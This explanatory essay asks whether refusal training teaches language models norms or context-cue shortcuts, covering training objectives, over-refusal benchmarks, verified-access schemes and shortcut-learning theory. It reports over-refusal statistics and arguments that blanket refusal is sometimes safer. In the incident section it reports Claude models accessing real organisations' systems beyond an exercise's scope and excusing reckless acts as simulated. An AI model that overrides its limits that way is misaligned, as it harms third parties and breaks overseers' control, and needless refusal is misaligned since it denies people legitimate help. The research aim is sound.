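# Refusals that depend on context cues: does training teach the norm or a shortcut?

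## Context cues, reasons and norms in refusal training

A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in text. After this stage, it may continue a request for help with a poisoning as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

The right answer to many of these requests depends on who is asking. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that shift power between people, contains a control item in which a postdoctoral researcher plans to take well over the prescribed dose of a medication during a hard week and wants help with the timing. Of 24 models, 22 refuse. A hospital pharmacist who asks about the upper dose limit of the same drug should normally get an answer. In both cases the model has only text to go on: a stated profession, instructions from the company that runs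 the application (the system prompt), the format of the input, a choice of words. Refusal training might teach a model why it should decline one request and help with the other, or only which pieces of text went with refusals in the training examples. It is often impossible to tell from the examples alone which of the two it learned.

### How refusal training works

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and attach to each the response they want: refusals for harmful prompts, helpful answers for ordinary ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives those responses a higher probability, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a prompt x and a target response y, it minimises

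L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the whole collection, where π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the next token. Harm appears nowhere in this formula. The refusal enters as a string of words for the model to imitate, and anything in the prompt that helps to predict that string will lower the loss.

The balance between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones in training matters a good deal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a common training objective, which adds the loss on refused harmful prompts, weighted by α, to the loss on answered harmless prompts, weighted by 1 − α. A larger α favours safety and may reduce usefulness. The number of refusals can be small. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough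 for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used 256 safety examples alongside 1,024 general ones. Small sets are convenient for developers, but a few hundred examples cannot cover the situations a deployed model meets, so the model must extrapolate from them for most of its later refusals.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used variant called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model produces several responses to one prompt. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines whether training makes that response more or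 less likely, and how strongly. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

What the model learns then depends heavily on the reward. Older refusal training rewarded the model for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced this at OpenAI with a product, r = h · s, where s scores the response's safety and h its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal may be perfectly safe and still get little reward, while one that includes an explanation and a safe alternative gets more. Developers also use written policies to produce examples and scores. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic trains its Claude models directly with its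 statement of how they should behave, using it to generate synthetic data and rank responses.

Separate filters, rather than the model's refusal training, block some requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of classifiers that screen requests to its Fable 5 model and, when they detect a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, switch the response to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone evaluating a model from outside needs to know whether the model declined or a filter intervened.

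### A prompt as reason and cue

A context cue is a feature of the input, such as a credential, tag, format or word, that a model can use to decide whether to refuse. The reason is the fact that justifies refusing or helping, such as likely harm or missing authorisation. Liu and colleagues write a prompt as X = (C, S), where C is the intent behind the request and S is the set of surface features that correlate with refusal in the training data but do not determine whether the request is harmful. The surface features they have in mind are the markers that a chat template wraps around a user's message and alarming words such as "exploit". The notation is more widely useful if C stands for whatever justifies the decision and S for all the cues that accompany it.

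Kim and Kim similarly divide prompts into semantic intent and superficial wording. They add that the division is a tool for reasoning about training and does not imply that a network keeps the two apart, and the same is true of C and S. Unlike a template marker, which carries no information about anyone's purpose, the line "I am a pharmacist" makes a legitimate purpose more probable, even though anyone can type it. The line still belongs in S because it is only evidence about the reason and can be present when the reason is absent.

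Suppose a developer builds a training set from questions about medication doses. In half of the prompts, the user says he is a pharmacist and asks something routine, and the target response is a helpful answer. In the other half, the user doesn't claim to be a pharmacist and plainly intends a dangerous dose, and the target response is a refusal. Let C = 1 when serious harm is likely and S = 1 when the pharmacist claim is missing. Then C = S on every training prompt.

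Suppose one model refuses when C = 1 and another refuses when S = 1. They respond identically to the whole training set, so they can reach the same loss and reward, and testing on those prompts cannot distinguish them. They differ when a father with no credentials asks for the highest safe dose of a children's painkiller. The model that follows the reason answers him, while the model that follows the cue refuses. When a user who says he is a pharmacist asks how much of a sedative his wife would fail to notice in her drink, the model that follows the reason refuses and the model that follows the cue helps.

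Two further rules fit the data just as well. The training set covers two of the four combinations of C and S and leaves the other two open, which allows 2² = 4 rules:

| Rule | Training prompts | Harmless question, no pharmacist line | Harmful request, pharmacist line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harm is likely | all correct | helps | refuses |
| Refuse if the line is missing | all correct | refuses wrongly | helps wrongly |
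| Refuse only if harm is likely and the line is missing | all correct | helps | helps wrongly |
| Refuse if harm is likely or the line is missing | all correct | refuses wrongly | refuses |

Every rule below the top row is a shortcut that fits the training data by using a cue and fails when the cue or the reason is present without the other. Good results in training don't explain why training would prefer one of these rules to another, which is a question for the theory of shortcut learning. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of behaviours tied to different cues, then gave it identical questions that opened with one of two trigger strings. Reinforcement learning on the questions with either string reduced performance on the questions with the other string to zero. The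 researchers built the model to fail this way, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Two opposite errors

The wrong refusals in the table are cases of over-refusal, in which the model declines a request it should have answered. The opposite error is wrongful help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists examples of both errors that its models should avoid. One example of excess caution is judging a request harmful based on its "superficial features".

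A model that refuses whenever the pharmacist line is missing makes both kinds of error. It refuses requests without the line even when there is no reason to refuse, and it helps once the line is typed even when the reason to refuse still holds. The last two rules in the table each make only one kind of error, so a developer can sensibly respond to them by training for more or less refusal. That approach does not suit this model. More refusal examples of the old sort, all without the line, would not change its behaviour, because it already refuses such requests. An evaluator who measures only over-refusal cannot distinguish this rule from the one in the bottom row, and one who measures only wrongful help cannot distinguish it from the one just above that.

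Real models make both kinds of mistake, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. When Kim and Kim trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on refusals in the usual format, an apology followed by an explanation, it refused to explain how to blow up a house but also how to blow up a balloon. It complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in one standard test and 39% of the prompts in another, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Liu and colleagues found both mistakes in safety-trained reasoning models. Alarming words triggered refusals of harmless requests, and the models resisted harmful prompts less well when the researchers removed the chat template and left only the request. These models seem to rely on two cues, vocabulary and the template, whereas the pharmacist example has one.

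Whether a model refuses can depend on wording even when the information requested is the same. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, a model with conventional refusal training, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It fully answered the version in dry engineering language and refused the blunter one. If the reason for refusing is what the answer would enable someone to do, that reason applies equally to both versions, so one of the two responses must be wrong. If the reason is the user's intent, o3's behavior is slightly easier to defend, though the blunter wording is weak evidence that the user plans to hurt anyone.

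Newer models over-refuse much less, at least by their developers' measures. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful single-turn requests and had some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also reported very low over-refusal in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. These rates are averages over collections of test prompts. A low average is good for users, but it is weak evidence of the rule behind the refusals unless the collection includes harmless requests without the usual reassurances and harmful requests with them.

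*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to the pharmacist example. It contains 22 pairs of clinical problems, with one version from a patient and one from a doctor. In one pair, the person has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years, has ten days of pills left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Abrupt withdrawal can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded responses, but gave the psychiatrist one in all five. Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors on a 0-to-4 scale of how much important information was left out.

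It is unclear how much of this is due to the credential. The paired versions also differ in tone, type of request and at least one clinical detail, and the doctor's version implies that a clinician will supervise the patient, which arguably changes the reason as well as the cue. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Opus's gap was 0.65 when it judged its own answers and 0.06 when Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged them. With Gemini as judge, most of the overall gap came from Llama 4. Scores on a physician's checklist are firmer evidence that the framing affects some actions more than others. On actions likely to conflict with safety training, models scored 68.9% for patients and 82.0% for doctors, while on other actions they scored 71.2% and 72.9%. So the framing does seem to affect what models withhold, but testing whether they follow a shortcut would require versions that differ only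 in the credential.

### What counts as a norm

For the purposes of training and testing, a model has a norm if it refuses when the reason for refusing holds and helps when it does not, even when the usual cues are missing, changed or misleading. Because this definition is about behaviour, one can test for a norm without first deciding whether the model understands medicine or cares what happens to the man's wife.

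*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) uses a similar idea. It tests whether models have a coherent policy, meaning that their verdicts stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation do, and respond when those features change. The researchers put nine models into three simulated jobs, one of them monitoring an industrial site with a developing chemical leak, and varied the wording and the stakes separately. No model was coherent in all three jobs, and paraphrasing alone shifted the rate of a given decision by up to 99 percentage points. These were dilemmas about whether to act, with two defensible options, so the figure does not carry over directly to refusals of harmful requests.

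Coherence is also a weaker requirement than having a norm. If every paraphrase of a dose question keeps the pharmacist line, a model that follows the line will look perfectly stable. A model that always declines to act would meet most of Libert and colleagues' conditions, failing only where everyone concerned prefers action and every authority permits it. They meant these conditions as a minimum for any set of values. A norm is more specific, so someone has to state the reason behind it and then check that refusals follow that reason.

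Philosophers draw a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of a *Nature* paper on the subject, explained the distinction to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). He and his co-authors propose tests that add or remove details in a scenario, some morally relevant and some not. For example, a lie may be excusable because it is part of a surprise party, but not because it is told on a Tuesday. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, but the proposed test is useful whether or not he is right.

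Asking a model for its reasons isn't enough to show what its refusals depend on. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier models wrote guides for scoring analyses of moral cases, and their guides captured 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people. A model could name most of what matters when asked and still refuse the father because he never said he was a pharmacist.

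Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token of a prompt. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of those numbers, and some directions separate prompts that the model will refuse from prompts that it will answer. A refusal direction also influences the refusal itself. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a simple classifier that predicted refusal from activations with over 95% accuracy, but its examples of non-refusal were harmless prompts, so it may have detected harmlessness as much as whether the model would answer. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how a model computes its refusals.

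## Deciding whether a refusal should depend on a cue

Some refusals ought to depend on a cue. A security firm may break into a client's network if the client has agreed, but doing so without that agreement is a crime. A model is right to help in the first case and decline in the second, even if the two requests differ only in the permission. So a refusal that changes with a credential or a tag is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. Whether it is a shortcut depends on how the cue relates to the reason for refusing, which someone has to settle before writing training examples or tests.

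### Three relations between cue and reason

The client's permission matters in itself, because missing authorisation is the reason to refuse and an authenticated authorisation removes that reason. A claimed profession, such as the pharmacist line, is only evidence about whether a reason to refuse applies. Other cues, such as a chat template, only correlate with the reason in the training data. An alarming word such as "exploit" is a less clear case. Attackers use it, but so do people who repair software, so it should count for almost nothing.

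A model with the norm would respond to a failed cue in different ways:

| Relation to the reason | Cue missing | Cue forged | Cue contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the difference (authenticated authorisation) | Declines whatever needs authorisation | Declines, since a forged permission permits nothing | Keeps to what the authorisation really covers |
| Is evidence (claimed profession) | Judges from the rest of the request | May help if nothing reveals the lie and little harm could follow | Gives the claim little or no weight |
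| Only correlates (template, alarming word) | Responds as before | Responds as before | Responds as before |

The last column lists defeaters, which are pieces of information that remove a cue's force. Some defeaters point to the opposite conclusion. A man who asks how much sedative he could give his wife without her noticing has revealed a harmful purpose, even if he really is a pharmacist. Others break the link between the cue and what it was evidence for. If a popular forum advises people to start by saying they are pharmacists, that claim becomes very weak evidence, even when a real pharmacist makes it.

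Bayes' rule makes the forum example more exact:

odds of harm given the cue = prior odds of harm × P(cue | harmful purpose) / P(cue | harmless purpose).

Suppose one dose question in 20 has a harmful purpose, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 19. If half of the harmless users say they are pharmacists and only a tenth of the harmful ones do, the odds for a user who makes the claim fall to 1 to 95. Once people learn that the claim gets answers, harmful users will make it as often as everyone else, and the odds will return to 1 to 19. A typed claim tends to lose its value as evidence because models rely on it. A developer can respond by letting less depend on the claim or by making it harder to fake.

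### A cue checked outside the model

OpenAI launched a pilot in February that gives vetted users more help with cybersecurity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Vetting makes it harder to fake a claim to be doing legitimate work. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone patching software or from someone planning an attack. Restrictions meant for attackers had also hindered legitimate work.

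OpenAI mostly verifies identity. Individuals submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026). They also need a paid plan and, under OpenAI's current rules, a physical security key. OpenAI asks companies that apply how they will use the service, and the person who signs the application must attest that the answers are accurate and then pass an ID check. All of this happens outside the conversation, and the result attaches to an account, workspace or project rather than to words in a prompt.

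By late November 2026 the programme was part of a product suite called Daybreak, and OpenAI offered two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments, and only organisations can apply. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for a company's users or projects, and on the newer models the user then has to switch it on for the request.

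How much a user gains from a verified cue depends on whether the refusals came from filters around the model or from the model's own training. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes the two. Blue access removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of advanced cybersecurity requests it completed rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%. The test covered tasks such as bypassing authentication, so the 2.0% does not apply to ordinary defensive work. For requests like those in the test, the verified cue works mainly by giving the user a different model. GPT-5.6-Cyber would presumably complete just as many of them for a thief who got into an approved account.

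Approved users still may not steal data, deploy malware, share their access with outsiders, or test systems that they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. The last rule shows the limit of the approval check. OpenAI knows who the user is and what the user has promised, but it has not asked the owner of a particular server whether he agreed to an attack on it. Approval therefore determines whether OpenAI will offer the user the more permissive service, but it is only evidence about whether a particular target is legitimate.

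Even so, an outside check has clear advantages over letting the model judge a claim in the text. A user can't pass it just by typing one false sentence or rephrasing the request, and OpenAI can withdraw access afterwards. But the check can also go wrong. A fault in the verification process led OpenAI to remove access from some individual Blue accounts and ask their owners to apply again. Honest researchers in regions without Daybreak also get the standard refusals. How many people a check shuts out depends largely on how strict the company makes it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations.

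Identity is better checked outside the model, but the model should still check for contradictions, because an identity check can't detect something in the conversation that undercuts the reason for helping. If a verified defender mentions that the server belongs to his former employer, only the model or a monitor that reads the exchange can act on it. OpenAI seems to accept this, since approved users can still meet refusals when a request looks abusive or too ambiguous. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also warns that permissive models may come with limits for customers whose use OpenAI cannot see.

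### A cue that the evidence contradicted

It can be hard for a model to notice that evidence contradicts its prompt. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had covered three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that reading and found that the models had been reckless and had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way.

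It was reasonable for the models to trust the instruction at the start, since the prompt was the best evidence they had. That defence gets weaker as the exercise goes on, particularly for Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning at about 1% of its steps.

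Anthropic's replays are partial evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 had learned a shortcut such as "this is a simulation, so anything goes". Just before the model committed to its most harmful plan, researchers added signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If its conduct had depended on believing in the simulation, that much doubt should have changed it. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, however, stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

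It is fair to call a model reckless if it goes ahead until no doubt remains. But the replays also fit a different rule, under which only an explicit statement can override an earlier one, however much indirect evidence there is. The position of a statement also mattered, since a reminder of the exercise's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

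Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong in another way. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In replays, it engaged with the real system about 69% of the time. This rate was 67% when the model saw a record showing that the business had existed for years, 23% when it saw a banner stating that access was not permitted, and zero when it saw a note from the operator. So Opus 4.7 did respond to authorisation, which is the right reason, but it raised the question in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. This looks more like a shortcut than the Mythos 5 case does, because the model treated a similar name and a working connection as permission until it saw something explicit to the contrary. When a mistake would be serious, the model should look for evidence that it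 lacks permission before it acts, rather than rely on someone else to supply it.

Training may have taught Mythos 5 to give too much weight to signs that it was in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concluded it was in one was usually right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that it was in a simulation. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause. In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

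### Rule-breaking as a cue for refusal

In those incidents a cue favoured going ahead and the defeaters favoured stopping, but the reverse also happens. A request for help getting round a rule is usually a reason for caution, since most rules protect someone, but it no longer justifies caution if the rule is unjust or absurd. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models recognise this.

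Pattison and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests for help evading a rule, involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. In the control cases, the rule was just and properly applied. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was defective, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Automated checks rejected cases in which the injustice was debatable or the method of evasion gave the model a separate reason to refuse. They then collected answers from 18 model configurations and had GPT-5.4 classify them.

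The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases where the rule did not deserve compliance, and in 4.2% of the control cases. The other 75.4% of answers to bad-rule cases count as refusals, including sympathetic ones that suggested a legal route but left the user unable to do what he asked about. More than half of the bad-rule cases called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, according to another automated check. The models still refused in 59.6% of the remaining bad-rule cases.

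Being more willing to help did not solve the problem. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the bad-rule cases but also 33.5% of the control cases, which Pattison and colleagues describe as permissiveness rather than better discrimination. That conclusion depends a little on the measure, because Grok-4's gap of 24.5 percentage points is slightly wider than the average of about 20. But it was only 1.7 times as likely to help against a bad rule as against a good one, while the models as a group were almost six times as likely. The ratio is the better guide if helping people evade good rules does serious damage. The GPT-5.4 configurations were far less willing to help, doing so in between 7.7% and 10.8% of the bad-rule cases.

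The evidence that models refuse is much stronger than the evidence that they often recognize a defect in a rule and refuse anyway. GPT-5.4 judged that answers engaged with the possible defect in 57.5% of bad-rule cases, but this includes any answer that treated the rule's standing as an open question, even if it then sided with the rule. Two human reviewers also found engagement less often than GPT-5.4 did.

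Another excuse for the models is that a deployed model has only the user's account, whereas the cases contain enough for a careful reader to see that the rule is bad. A tenant who describes a discriminatory housing policy may have left something out, so it is reasonable to give his story somewhat less weight. How much less depends on the harm that would follow if the story were false. Little harm would follow from a false story about a housing association's rule on paint colours, so a model that still refuses unless the story is certain is hard to defend.

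### When a plain rule is safer

Some designers would accept many of these refusals in exchange for a rule that everyone can predict. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude that clear rules make violations easier to spot and models harder to manipulate. It generally prefers judgement, but thinks rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgement may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. OpenAI adds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent, and that specific guidance makes responses to similar prompts more consistent.

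A rough calculation shows how far this argument goes. Take all the requests that carry some cue, and let p be the share that are harmful. Case-by-case judgement wrongly helps with a share m of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses a share f of the harmless ones. Let H be the cost of helping with a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing everything with the cue costs (1 − p)R per request, on average, while judgement costs pmH + (1 − p)fR. The rule is cheaper when

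pmH > (1 − p)(1 − f)R.

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful (p), and a model using judgement helps with 10% of those (m) and refuses 20% of the rest. The rule is then better only if the harm from helping with a harmful request (H) is more than about 800 times the harm from refusing a harmless one (R). Helping with a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold, but helping with a paint-colour rule does not. Anthropic's conditions fit the same inequality: severe errors raise H, weak judgement raises m, and an opening for manipulation raises both m and p.

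The calculation assumes that harmful requests cannot escape the rule, which is false for many cues. If a model refuses dose questions without the pharmacist line, or requests containing the word "exploit", anyone with a harmful purpose can add the line or choose another word. A plain rule is safer only when the cue is hard to add or remove, such as a verified account or a topic that any useful answer would have to cover. Even then, the model will refuse some people who should get help, such as an honest researcher whom OpenAI has not approved. From outside, those refusals look the same as refusals caused by a shortcut, so a developer should write down in advance which ones it accepts and why.

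## Why training can settle on the cue, and how that shows during a run

A developer can decide that a model should ignore a cue and still train one that follows it. When two rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. Researchers developed much of the theory on image classifiers, years before anyone applied it to refusals.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

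*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many separate failures as shortcut learning. In one case, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

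They also trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures, so testing on new pictures with the same arrangement could not show which rule the network had learned. Refusal data has the same problem. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the prompts for testing, a high score on them is no evidence against a shortcut, because the cue still appears alongside the reason to refuse.

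Geirhos and colleagues say that collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps. Which rule a network learns also depends on its architecture, loss and optimisation method. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used position to separate stars from moons. Blocking the cue in this way would not work for a typed credential, because a model that cannot read the credential also cannot give it the modest weight it deserves.

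### The training signal in 1,000 prompts

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training prompts, half are harmful. Every harmful prompt contains an alarming word, and no harmless prompt does. As with the pharmacist line, a model that follows the cue and a model that follows the reason both get all 1,000 right and can have the same loss.

Now let 20 of the prompts separate the two rules: ten harmless ones with the word and ten harmful ones without it. The cue rule still scores 98%, which on most dashboards would look like a finished model. It also captures most of the available reduction in loss. The best a model can do with the cue alone is to give 98% probability to the response that the cue predicts, for an average loss of

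−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.098.

A model that assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two outcomes has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so using the cue alone achieves about 86% of the possible reduction in loss.

Training pushes the model towards the reason much less once the model has learned to follow the cue. Suppose each response is a single choice between refusing and helping, and the model decides by a weighted sum of the cue and the reason. In supervised fine-tuning, each prompt then pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong response. At the start that probability is 0.5 for every prompt, so the total pull towards the reason is 500. Once the model follows the cue with 98% confidence, the 980 ordinary prompts pull with 0.02 each and the 20 separating prompts with 0.98 each, for a total of 19.6 + 19.6 = 39.2. This is about 8% of the initial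 pull, and half of it comes from the 20 separating prompts. Without them, the pull would keep shrinking as the model grew more confident, to about 20 at 98% confidence and 1 at 99.9%. A few separating prompts therefore matter, although a short run may end before they have much effect.

Reinforcement learning makes less use of the separating prompts. Liu and colleagues prove that in group relative policy optimisation, a prompt contributes nothing if all the responses to it earn the same reward, because each reward minus the group's average is then zero. Suppose the model writes four responses per prompt and follows the cue 98% of the time, so that it gets a separating prompt right 2% of the time. Only about 8% of the groups for such prompts will contain both a right and a wrong response (1 − 0.98⁴ − 0.02⁴), so 20 prompts yield fewer than two useful groups per pass through the data. The other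 980 prompts yield about 76, and in all of them the response that the cue predicts earns the reward. Liu and colleagues reasonably saved computation by discarding prompts on which the model always failed or always succeeded, but if a model already follows a cue, the prompts it always fails may be the ones that would expose this.

### Why the cue comes first

This arithmetic explains why a model might keep relying on a cue, but not why it would learn the cue first. In the example, the pull towards the cue starts at 480, slightly less than the pull towards the reason. The usual explanation for learning the cue first is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules.

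In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. They also joined pairs of images, so that one class showed a handwritten zero above a car and the other a handwritten one above a truck. Either half was enough to classify the picture. When they shuffled the digits between pictures, the trained networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the vehicles did not affect accuracy, because the networks had ignored them completely. In another data set, the networks relied on the simplest feature even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%. This result is worryingly similar to the case of the 98% cue rule.

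These data sets were artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and their own definition covers only networks with a single hidden layer. The idea is also harder to apply to refusals because the networks in these experiments started with no knowledge of digits or trucks, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about harm before refusal training begins. Harm may therefore be a simpler feature for a language model than the theory would suggest.

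In a second mechanism, gradient starvation, learning one feature can prevent a network from learning another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers a class where every example has one feature and only some have a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class perfectly, but the trained network is not confident about an example that has only the rarer one. According to *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), the network learns the stronger feature quickly and then classifies the examples with that feature correctly. Those examples therefore contribute little to the gradient, and too little signal remains to teach the network anything else.

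They define this formally. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making i stronger leaves the network less responsive to j. The square matters, because in their simplified setting a feature's influence on the output initially grows in proportion to s². A cue three times as strong as the reason starts about nine times as fast. Their proof covers two overlapping features, two classes and very wide networks whose output is almost linear in the weights. In a small experiment with an ordinary network, longer training, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to make it use the second feature. A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming very confident on the strength of one feature, worked.

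Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can prevent overfitting, because the model ignores weaker features, if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as it was in training. But people can change most context cues, so a cue that was reliable in training may not be reliable in use.

### Which of two features a language model learns

Experiments in 2026 tested this competition in language models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two ways, such as Spanish code and English prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. They repeated the test with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, training on both combinations of each pair. From the results, they calculated a strength for each feature. The difference between two strengths predicts the log-odds that the model will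 follow one feature rather than the other. For pairs left out of the calculation, the strengths correctly predicted which feature the model would follow 92.4% of the time.

Features that affect the whole text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, which is a concern for refusal training. Harmfulness was more competitive in a model with 27 billion parameters. The passages also gave harmful advice rather than asking for harmful help, so the ranking applies only loosely to requests. But when the researchers trained models to refuse or comply instead of choosing a label, the refusals followed the same winning feature a little over 90% of the time when the two features differed clearly in strength. Developers who deliberately add tags to training data rely on the same tendency.

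Two findings bear on how to repair a data set. The effect of counterexamples depended on their number, not on their share of the data, so 20 separating prompts should help about as much in a set of 10,000 as in the 1,000-prompt example. The researchers also trained on three of the four combinations of two features and tested on the missing one. In the medication example, this would mean adding the harmless question from the father without credentials to the training data, then testing the model on the request from the supposed pharmacist who wants to sedate his wife. The model handled the missing combination correctly for 69% of feature pairs. It failed mostly when the intended feature was much weaker than the cue, and the failures were concentrated among safety features such as lying. A developer who adds only harmless prompts to reduce over-refusal therefore risks having the model mishandle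 harmful ones.

An AI system carried out most of this work under human direction. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but gave their overall explanation about an 80% chance of being right.

### Does the training method matter?

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from judgements of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse response, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses marked good or bad. The researchers planted a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data and tested 162 trained models, using three sizes of Llama and nine data sets.

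The extra contamination often made little difference. When correct solutions to maths problems always contained certain common words, raising contamination from 10% to 90% changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points for every method. DPO and KTO were already far ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 10%, and supervised fine-tuning did not get worse at 90%. Their lead is therefore weak evidence that they resist cues better, although Shuieh and colleagues describe them as more robust in maths.

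The clearest failure was on questions about a document, where the preferred training response was always "no answer". Going from 10% to 90% cut accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8% for supervised fine-tuning, from 30.7% to 20.0% for KTO and from 30.9% to 28.4% for DPO. This is the closest task in the comparison to refusal training, because one stock response was right for a large share of the prompts. However, none of the tasks involved harmful requests, and most of the planted patterns were in the responses rather than the prompts. The comparison gives a reason to worry about data full of identical refusals, but it is a weak basis for choosing a training method.

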